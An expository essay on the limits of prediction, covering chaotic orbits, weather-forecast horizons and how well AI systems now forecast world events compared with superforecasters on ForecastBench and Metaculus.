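Some quantities stay the same however chaotic the motion is. Heninger's pinball never changes speed, and an isolated group of black holes keeps the same total energy. The solar system's total energy hardly constrains the inner planets, because the giant planets are so much heavier that a small exchange of energy with them could disrupt the inner planets' orbits. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, looked for something else that could explain why these planets usually remain stable for a thousand times their Lyapunov time.

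Mogavero and colleagues calculated how fast errors grow in different directions in a model of the inner planets. The fastest errors grow by a factor of *e* in about five million years, and the slowest in about 500 million. They link the slowest growth to combinations of the orbits' properties that are almost conserved, which seem to keep the orbits from changing shape too quickly. So nobody can calculate which side of the Sun the Earth will be on 200 million years from now, but its distance from the Sun will almost certainly be about the same as today.

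A system can also be chaotic in some conditions and regular in others. In *Chaotic Billiards*, Korsch and Zimmer describe frictionless tables whose shape determines how the ball moves. On a circular table, the ball always meets the cushion at the same angle, so errors grow only in proportion to time. Some other shapes make every path chaotic, but most produce a mixture of regular and chaotic paths.

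Triples of stars or black holes also have a mixture of regular and chaotic motion. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes a search for starting positions of three bodies that lead to regular motion. Each closer look revealed smaller regular and chaotic regions, even when neighbouring positions were less than a hundredth of a Planck length apart. A tiny error does not change the outcome if a triple starts well inside a regular region, but near a boundary a predictor might be unable to tell which kind of region the triple is in.

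Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune move very regularly. Kaib and Raymond cite calculations in which the slow rhythms of their orbits change by only about one part in 10,000 to 100,000 over five billion years, if no star passes close by. *Terminal instability of the Solar System triggered by stochastic solar mass loss* (2026) argues that the dying Sun could shed its outer layers in uneven clumps, and that the resulting kicks could make the outer planets' orbits unstable too.

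Statistics often remain predictable after individual paths become unpredictable. Boekholt and colleagues compared rough simulations of their triples with extremely precise ones. The same triple could break up at very different times in the two sets, but the distributions of lifetimes were statistically indistinguishable. Similarly, nobody can follow the molecules in a tyre, but a gauge measures their pressure, and engineers can predict how it will change with temperature. Hammett's example is that butterflies flapping their wings can't make it snow in New York in July, but they might make it rain there on six days instead of seven.

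The estimated odds that a planet will collide with another body have also stayed fairly similar. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) used a simplified model to run 10,560 simulations, and 42 of them (0.4%) ended in a collision. In the 2009 simulations, 16 of 2,501 did (0.6%). With so few collisions, chance could account for the difference.

But accurate odds depend on having the right laws, as in the fish pond example. Laskar reports that leaving out general relativity raises the calculated chance of planetary collisions within five billion years from about 1% to 60%. Relativity makes the long axis of Mercury's orbit turn about 8% faster, which helps keep it from turning at the same rate as Jupiter's.

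In some systems, even a correct model would not give reliable probabilities. Heninger and Johnson point out in *Superintelligence is not omniscience* that the statistics of a chaotic system can themselves change unpredictably over time. A system may also have several long-term patterns of behaviour, and tiny differences at the start may determine which one it follows. A superintelligence might find regularities in such systems that people have missed, but it could not work out details that depend on differences too small for it to measure.

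## Experiments on how far ahead weather can be predicted

Weather forecasting is the best-measured test of whether prediction can have an intrinsic horizon, one that no better instrument, model or computer could extend. Forecasting centres have published global forecasts every day for decades, and they can compare each one with the weather that followed.

Meteorologists often score a forecast by how well it predicts the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. Maps of this height show the large highs and lows that bring most of the weather outside the tropics. Forecasters subtract the normal height for the place and season from both the predicted map and the real one, then calculate the correlation between the two results. A perfect forecast scores 1, and meteorologists usually call a forecast useful if it scores at least 0.6. By this measure,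 Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), put the useful range of the best global forecasts at about 10 days, up from 7 days thirty years earlier. Forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths have improved even faster. Those made five days ahead in 2016 had smaller errors than those made two days ahead in 1990.

### The two-week estimate

Researchers can run a computer model of the atmosphere twice from slightly different starting points, which is impossible with the real atmosphere. They treat one run as the real weather and the other as the forecast, and measure how quickly the two diverge. Lorenz (1982) describes this as common practice.

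In 1966 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney examined how quickly small errors grew in three early models of the global atmosphere and settled on a doubling time of five days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen, Pielke and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of the result and quotes the panel's conclusion that the limit was "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

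The two-week limit was a rough extrapolation. An error that doubles every five days grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. In one set of runs, forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere lost all skill after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the pattern of the initial error. In another model, errors grew slowly during the first month, when the winds were almost periodic, and began to double every six or seven days only when the winds became more irregular. Joseph Smagorinsky, who had built one of the models, later concluded that the limit was at least three weeks.

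By the horizon formula, every halving of the initial error would add another five days, however small the error already was, so a fixed doubling time sets no intrinsic limit on how far ahead weather can be predicted.

### Lorenz's finite limit

In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason why better observations might eventually stop extending how far ahead forecasters can predict. A storm system contains clouds, and each cloud contains smaller eddies. Errors in the smaller motions grow faster, and they spread to the larger ones. Better observations of the storm therefore leave a forecaster with smaller errors that grow more quickly.

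Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with a simple calculation. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that a model with boxes 10 kilometres wide can forecast storms seven days ahead, and that the observations are perfect. If someone halves the width of the boxes, the remaining errors are in motions half as large. If those errors grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only three and a half days. The next halving adds half as much again, and so on:

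7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 14 days.

The sum in brackets, *S*, is exactly 2. The terms after the first add up to half of *S*, so *S* = 1 + *S*/2. The table compares this with a world in which errors grow equally fast at every scale.

| Width of the boxes | Horizon if errors grow twice as fast at each smaller scale | Horizon if errors grow equally fast at every scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 7 days | 7 days |
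| 5 km | 10.5 days | 14 days |
| 2.5 km | 12.25 days | 21 days |
| 1.25 km | 13.1 days | 28 days |
| About 10 m | 13.99 days | 77 days |
| Infinitely small | 14 days | No limit |

The factor doesn't have to be a half. If each halving adds *r* times as much as the one before, the total is

*T*/(1 − *r*),

where *T* is the original horizon. This is finite whenever *r* is less than 1. A rough estimate of *r* comes from the time an eddy takes to turn over, which is its size divided by its speed. In ordinary three-dimensional turbulence, an eddy's speed is proportional to the cube root of its size. Its turnover time is then proportional to its size to the power 2/3, so *r* is about 0.63 and the total is about 2.7*T*. If speed shrinks in direct proportion to size, all eddies take equally long to turn over, *r* is 1 and there is no limit.

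Whether Lorenz's limit exists therefore depends on how the wind's energy is divided between large and small motions. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (2008) notes that the main objection to his 1969 model was that Lorenz used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a distribution of energy typical of three-dimensional turbulence. Zhang and colleagues say there is growing evidence that errors in motions smaller than large storm systems do behave much as they would in that kind of turbulence.

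Using values chosen to resemble the Earth's atmosphere, Lorenz calculated that individual cumulus clouds were predictable for about an hour, storm systems for a few days and the largest patterns for a few weeks. *Climatic Predictability* (Lorenz, 1975) describes how errors in the smallest motions could spoil a forecast even if its large-scale starting data were perfect. These errors reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they have caused errors of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind over larger areas. The larger-scale errors then double every three days, just as they would if they had been present at the start, until the forecast is no better than a guess.

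For every predictor except Laplace's demon, reducing the error to one part in 10<sup>100</sup> would barely extend the horizon. But nobody has proved that such a horizon exists. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid motion really have this property, and Lorenz warned that his own conclusions relied on assumptions he could not rigorously defend. Kerry Emanuel, who worked with Zhang, therefore overstated the case when he said in a Penn State news release that Lorenz had "proved" it.

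Lorenz later asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. Roger Pielke and two colleagues argued in *Butterfly effects*, a 2024 letter in Physics Today, that it could not, because friction between molecules would damp out such a small movement. Their objection hardly affects how far ahead weather can be predicted, because in Palmer's example all the motions smaller than 10 metres together add only about ten minutes to the forecast.

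### Tests with detailed weather models

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit using a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with a grid spacing of about 9 kilometres, the finest of any global model then in daily use. They ran groups of ten 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting points differed by as much as the real uncertainty in the observations, and in the other by only a tenth as much. They also ran a single pair of forecasts using an American model with 3-kilometre spacing.

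Reducing the initial error tenfold extended useful forecasts by up to five days, from about 10 days to about 15. According to Lorenz's theory, each further tenfold reduction would add less time than the one before.

One of the dates illustrates the loss of predictability. In early January 2016 a severe cold spell hit northern Europe, while most of the United States had normal or slightly warm weather. The main forecast, made 15 days earlier, missed the European cold. Another forecast, whose starting conditions differed by far less than any observing system could detect, predicted slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States.

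The experiment covered only two short periods and assumed that the model was perfect. Critics raised concerns about the method, but Zhang, Magnusson and colleagues maintained in a 2020 reply that the gain was at most five days. Other experiments with detailed models have given slightly longer limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

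AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how the atmosphere usually changes from one moment to the next, instead of solving the equations of physics. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own output as the input for the next six hours.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast to look for starting conditions that would lead to better forecasts. They worked with a version that divides the globe into squares of one degree, about 110 kilometres wide at the equator. For each forecast they did the following:

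1. They started from ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather from observations, and ran GraphCast for two days.
2. They compared every six-hourly result with the weather that ERA5 shows for that time, and added up the squared errors.
3. They worked backwards through the neural network to calculate how a small change in each starting value would affect this total, and moved all the values slightly in the direction that reduced it.
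4. They repeated this up to 100 times, lengthened the forecast by three days and began again, until it covered 14 days.

They did this for 732 starting times, at midnight and noon on every day of 2020. After ten days, the squared error was 86% lower on average than in forecasts from the unadjusted data, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. An 86% cut in squared error means that the typical error fell by roughly 63%.

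For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the adjustment to 32 days. These forecasts were about as accurate after 15 days as the ordinary ones were after five. They stayed above the usual threshold of 0.6 for 27.5 days and kept some statistically significant skill until day 33.

Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions using the same weather they then scored the forecast on, so to improve the forecast for 20 June, they had to know what happened on 20 June. Their result shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from some starting condition, but not that the atmosphere was in that condition or that anyone could have found it at the time.

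The 14-day adjustments kept helping after day 14, when the forecasts were scored against weather the method had not used. This is also unsurprising, because the forecasts were already close to the real weather on day 14, and an ordinary forecast started then would have had some skill for another week or more.

Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to think that their results were not just overfitting. The adjustment never failed, and running it ten times longer hardly improved the results, whereas a method that could fit anything should have kept improving. They could change only about 1.6% as many starting values as there were later values to match. But that is still more than ten million adjustable values for each forecast, and weather at neighbouring places and times is so similar that the later values amount to far fewer independent facts. They also checked that the forecasts had not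 improved simply by becoming smoother, and got similar results in twelve cases with a different reconstruction of past weather.

The changes look partly realistic. They were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions, and on average they strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But when Vonich and Hakim added only the average change to the starting data, the forecast error fell by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from changes specific to each date, which a forecaster could not have known in advance.

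The strongest evidence of fitting comes from a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. If the adjusted data simply described the atmosphere better, they should improve the forecasts of any good model. In Pangu-Weather they reduced the squared error by at most 21%, on day 4, compared with 62% in GraphCast on the same day, and they made some forecasts worse. The test put the adjusted data at some disadvantage, because GraphCast starts from two moments six hours apart and Pangu-Weather starts from only one. Pangu-Weather also has a finer grid and leaves out some of the quantities that Vonich and Hakim had adjusted. Even so, much of the improvement in GraphCast probably came from compensating for its own mistakes. An earlier study by the same two researchers, of a single heatwave in 2021, found similar gains in both models, but this similarity did not hold in the larger sample.

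Better starting data would also have to be extremely precise. When Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states, the differences doubled about once a day from day 3 on. At that rate, an error grows by a factor of more than 100 million between day 3 and day 30.

### AI models without a butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuitable for measuring Lorenz's limit. In 2023 the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig made the initial errors in a forecast a thousand times smaller. In physics-based models these tiny errors grew very fast at first, as Lorenz had argued, so most of the advantage soon disappeared. The errors did not grow this fast in Pangu-Weather, another AI model. Anyone who relied on that model would conclude that much better measurements could extend forecasts far beyond two weeks.

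*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the missing error growth to the coarse resolution of the models' training data. ERA5 describes the atmosphere on a grid of about 31 kilometres, and most AI models learn from snapshots 6 to 24 hours apart. Individual clouds and gusts are too small or too brief to appear in such data, so a model cannot learn how errors in them grow.

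To test this explanation, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which eight large, slow quantities interact with 256 small, fast ones. They trained neural networks of the same design on different parts of the system's history. A network trained only on the large quantities, at widely spaced times, forecast them well and showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on all the quantities at every time step reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors, but its forecasts of the large quantities were about seven times worse.

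The coarse data helped because the network could learn the average effect of the small motions without following each one. Errors in its large quantities grew about eight times more slowly than in the true system. The slower growth doesn't make the true system any less chaotic, so an estimate of its intrinsic limit based on the network's error growth would be much too long.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has four networks that predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead. They ran each network repeatedly to make longer forecasts. With 24-hour steps, forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and tiny errors grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days and tiny errors grew quickly.

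Part of this drop may have a simpler cause, which is that a model with 1-hour steps uses its own output 24 times a day, and each step can add a new error. But the number of steps cannot explain the whole drop, because in the Lorenz 96 tests a network with very short steps still had mostly slow error growth if its training data left out the small quantities. The 1-hour model also became unstable near the poles and produced too much fine detail, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its rapid error growth is the real butterfly effect.

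Coarse data may also explain why AI models can reconstruct past weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a network to work backwards from today's weather to yesterday's, and it had useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for a similar network working forwards. This should be practically impossible with the full equations, because friction and mixing smooth out small differences over time, so running the calculation backwards rapidly magnifies every small error. Networks trained on data that leaves out the smallest motions mostly avoid this problem.

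Forecasting the weather from past data as well as AI models do once seemed impossible. One method is to find an earlier day with nearly identical weather and see what followed, but a 1994 estimate suggested that this would require about 10<sup>30</sup> years of records. AI models work with about 40 years, partly because they learn general patterns instead of searching for a matching day, and perhaps also because they do not have to match small motions in the atmosphere.

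Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing growth differently, suggesting that small errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems. In that case, an AI model without a butterfly effect would be closer to the truth. They also point out that they compared GraphCast with the real atmosphere, whereas most earlier estimates compared one model run with another. This is a fair point, because those estimates are only as good as the models. But the comparison with reality came after the fitting, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

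### Models that forecast probabilities

Newer AI models produce many possible forecasts instead of one, and the spread of those forecasts should show how uncertain the weather is. If errors grow too slowly in such a model, its forecasts will be too similar and will understate the uncertainty.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of these models with ECMWF's physics-based system. FourCastNet 3, GenCast and ECMWF's AIFS-ENS learn entirely from data, while NeuralGCM-ENS combines a neural network with physical equations for the large-scale winds. The comparison used 50 five-day forecasts from each system, all starting on 26 June 2021.

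The AI models did well on patterns thousands of kilometres across. Three of them began with too little spread between forecasts but reached the physics-based system's level within about 12 hours. In all four models, the largest differences between forecasts gradually moved from smaller to larger patterns, as they should.

The results were worse for patterns about 400 kilometres across. NeuralGCM-ENS started with less than a tenth of the proper spread at this scale, and the spread did not grow quickly to make up the difference. The other three models started with about the right spread, which left little room for growth, so this comparison could not show whether they would have reproduced the rapid growth. However, all three mishandled the wind's energy, which moves from small motions to larger ones in the physics-based system but built up in the small motions in GenCast and AIFS-ENS. The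 models' good scores therefore do not guarantee realistic physics, although Chen and colleagues used a single starting date and the details may differ in other weather.

### Predicting further ahead with less detail

Forecasters can often predict further ahead if they predict in less detail. A wet month may be predictable even though nobody can forecast a particular shower three weeks ahead. ECMWF reported in 2015 that its forecasts of the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of rain and cloud that moves slowly around the tropics, had skill for about 27 days. It could forecast monthly average sea temperatures linked to El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, months ahead.

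| What the forecast describes | Approximate horizon |
|---|---|
| An individual cumulus cloud | 1 hour |
| Highs and lows on a particular day | 10 days |
| The same, with initial errors ten times smaller | 15 days |
| The Madden–Julian Oscillation | 27 days |
| Monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño | Months |

Large patterns can be predicted further ahead partly because their errors grow more slowly, and partly because the ocean changes much more slowly than the air and keeps influencing the weather. Lorenz suggested that the horizon might keep lengthening as the weather is averaged over longer periods. For example, annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. Some very imprecise forecasts are almost certain to be right, such as that the next ice age will not have begun a century from now.

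Coarse-graining sometimes leaves out detail that matters. AI weather models, for example, do worse on unprecedented storms, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether physics missing from the models' training data is part of the reason. Many physics-based models leave out sound waves, but this is harmless because sound waves have almost no effect on the weather, and it saves a lot of computing.

Researchers still disagree about where the two-week figure comes from and what it means. Shen and colleagues compare it to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady rate, and regard both as extrapolations from experience rather than laws of physics. They also point out that Lorenz's 1969 model left out friction and the process by which large storms draw energy from temperature differences. Durran and Gingrich (2014) question how much the smallest scales matter in practice.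 In the two winter storms they studied, the starting data were most uncertain at the largest scales, so measuring large patterns better might help more than measuring tiny ones.

The two estimates differ by weeks. If Zhang and colleagues are right, a superintelligence with instruments ten times better than today's could forecast the highs and lows of a particular day about five days further ahead than people can now. If Vonich and Hakim are right, it might forecast them a month ahead. To find out which is right, researchers would have to work out the better starting conditions from past observations alone and then use them to forecast weather that has not happened yet.

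## How well AI systems forecast human affairs

Researchers test predictions about elections, wars and court rulings by asking forecasters for probabilities and comparing them with what happens. On questions with answers due within a few months, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Nobody knows how much better a forecaster could do. For the weather, researchers can estimate the limit by running a simulation twice from slightly different starting conditions and seeing how soon the two runs diverge, but nobody has the equations needed to do this for human affairs.

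### Scoring a probability

Researchers usually grade yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, they take the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so lower is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

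Suppose that an event has a chance *q* of happening and a forecaster says *p*. The expected score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

A forecaster can remove the left-hand term by finding the right probability, but no forecaster can remove the right-hand term. If the true probability is 70%, for example, nobody can expect to score better than 0.21 on that question.

With real questions nobody knows *q*, but another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to split a score into three parts that researchers can measure. They group the questions by the probability the forecaster gave. If a share *w* of the questions received the probability *p*, a fraction *f* of those events happened, and a fraction *b* of all the events happened, then

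Brier score = Σ*w*(*p* − *f*)² − Σ*w*(*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*),

where Σ means adding up over the groups.

- Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match what happens. If 70% of the events that someone calls 70% likely do occur, the error in this part is zero.
- Resolution is how well the forecaster separates events that will probably happen from those that probably won't. It lowers the score, so more is better.
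- Inherent uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall, so it is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

Suppose there are 100 questions, each about whether a particular event will happen. Forty of the events happen, 35 from the first 50 questions and 5 from the other 50.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Inherent uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
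| 40% for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 70% for the first 50, 10% for the rest | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 100% for the first 50, 0% for the rest | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| The right answer every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0 |

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being precise. If 40% of the events in a set happen, someone who gives every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events are more likely.

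The irreducible error is the forecast error that remains when a predictor has used everything available as well as possible. It sets the lowest achievable score. Inherent uncertainty does not, despite its name, since a forecaster who knew every answer would score 0. If 70% and 10% are the best probabilities anyone could give, the irreducible error in this example is 0.15. It is lower if some overlooked clue distinguishes the 35 events that happened from the 15 that did not. The scores alone do not show whether such a clue exists.

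### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell what would and would not happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days.

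ForecastBench is the institute's continuing test of AI forecasters. A new round of 500 yes-or-no questions starts every two weeks, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. A program generates half of them, called dataset questions, from sources such as economic statistics, conflict records and Wikipedia. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots than usual over a particular 30-day period. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Because different forecasters answer different questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for question difficulty.

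In October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted score of 0.081, where lower is better. The best AI model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, which was about two years older, scored 0.131. The superforecasters closed 68% of the gap between the score for always answering 50% and a perfect score, and GPT-4.5 closed 60%. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected AI to match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

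By July the leading system came from a company called Cassi AI. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews their reasoning and sets the final probability. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference like the one observed about 41% of the time. For the best systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, and the institute wrote that they had "likely" reached parity. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked slightly above the superforecasters.

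### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, holds a seasonal cup that people and AI systems can both enter. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI came third. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that Metaculus users put the chance of an AI winning the summer cup at 15%. When that cup ended on 5 September, AI systems had finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond one ship's passengers.

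Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. But a cup has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. By Alexander's count, only two of the ten spring leaders on each side, human and AI, were among the leaders again partway through the summer. The Hindustan Times also notes that the people who enter are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

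Metaculus runs a more controlled comparison called FutureEval, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. It scores the bots relative to the professionals, with zero meaning equal performance. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it.

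The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). To show the size of each gap, the last column assumes that the professionals gave a 70% probability to what happened.

| Season | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast by the bots |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
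| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

In the summer results, published on 1 December 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question. That lead is far too small to be statistically significant (*p* = 0.935). The *p*-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the true difference could be several points in either direction.

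Four of the ten human professionals still beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten individual places, down from nine in the spring. Most bots were much worse than the leading ones. When Wilson combined all 274 bots into one team, the team scored −12.08.

### Old human scores and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the announcement of parity within about a week of its publication. Its response, *Not So Fast*, points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with little chance to update them. Superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams, and experiments have found that teams are more accurate than individuals. The superforecasters on ForecastBench also answered different questions from the newest AI systems, so the institute has to compare the two through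 a chain of older models. The institute has acknowledged that this comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

FutureEval largely avoids this problem. Its professionals make new forecasts each season on the same questions as the bots, and can read and discuss one another's predictions. The gap between people and machines has nearly closed there too, so the old scores are probably not the main reason for the result on ForecastBench.

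Another objection is that AI systems may be copying prediction markets. Entrants in ForecastBench's main tournament can see the probability that a prediction market gave to each market question ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with these probabilities, and that 26 of 122 were identical to them.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much copying could achieve. ForecastBench now publishes scores on an index from 0 to 100, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that 50 is equivalent to always saying 50% and 100 is perfect. On market questions in August 2026, the index looked like this:

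| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without market probabilities | 51.5 |
| The same models, with market probabilities | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copied the probabilities shown | 70.9 |
| Anyone who copied the market on the day of the deadline | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the market probabilities they had been shown. No entry was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Most of the AI models would have done better by copying the market probabilities exactly. Copying alone would not explain Cassi's score, even if its system had looked up the latest market figures. The superforecasters had also seen the market probabilities, and some mentioned them in their reasoning.

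Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market but relied heavily on market data. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improved the Brier score for that question by only 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut rates, a 100% forecast would have received the worst possible score.

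### Longer forecasts and harder questions

The contests provide little evidence about how well AI systems forecast years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an advantage in such forecasts, but good AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this properly. Alexander asked two AI systems how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave estimates of 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three estimates could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can score them until 2040.

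Forecasts about a simulated world can be checked sooner. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations build cities, develop technologies and fight wars. They gave AI models a report on a game at turn 60, asked them to forecast later turns, then let the game continue. Across nine models, the average Brier score rose from 0.205 for forecasts 30 turns ahead to 0.287 at 150 turns, and was 0.264 at 210. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the models' average at the two longer horizons.

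The models also became overconfident. They gave a value that each civilisation's treasury should fall below only 10% of the time, but in the longest forecasts it did so about half the time. They made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so they had read the reports correctly. But the models were older than the top systems in the 2026 contests, and skill at Freeciv may not carry over to world affairs.

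Decision-makers often want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. It is also hard to check whether a forecaster has understood cause and effect. For example, an economy might be weak after a change of government because the new government harmed it, or because a weak economy had led voters to change the government. In the strategy game Freeciv, researchers can test cause and effect directly by loading a saved game, changing one thing and seeing what follows.

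Progress in AI has been unusually hard to forecast. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. A single miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but according to Astral Codex Ten, forecasters have underestimated AI every year. This may be because they usually start from how often similar things happened in the past, which works badly when the pace of change is new.

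### The irreducible-error prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of trained people using simple automated tools. They argued that AI can far surpass people only at tasks where human limitations matter a great deal, such as chess. They think most of the remaining error in forecasting is irreducible because the events involve so much chance, and that people are already close to the limit of accuracy.

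Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about much else, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that he had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He thinks that if AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, but if it keeps improving, people should worry that it will do the same in other skills. He expected to have a good idea within a year of which it would be, and a decisive answer within two.

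The prediction has held so far, since the bots have not yet beaten Metaculus's team of professionals. But its implications for other skills are less clear than Alexander suggests. If forecasting has a ceiling because world events involve chance, we can infer little from that about a skill such as mathematics, which chance does not limit.

### Why individual lives are hard to predict

Sociologists have also looked for irreducible error in the lives of individual people. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the household had suffered material hardship, and whether a parent had been laid off. The researchers had detailed survey data on more than 4,200 families,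 starting from each child's birth.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best of 160 submissions scored 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. Because the score measures the reduction in squared error, 0.23 means the typical error was only about 12% smaller than with that guess. Complex machine-learning models did only slightly better than a basic statistical model that used four pieces of information about each family.

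To find out why, Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for a study published in 2024. They distinguished irreducible error from learning error. Irreducible error comes from what the data leave out, such as a topic missing from the survey or an event after the last interview. Learning error comes from having too few examples or a model that uses them poorly. A more intelligent predictor with the same data could reduce only the learning error. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes the low scores partly to the years of unpredictable events between the survey data and the outcomes.

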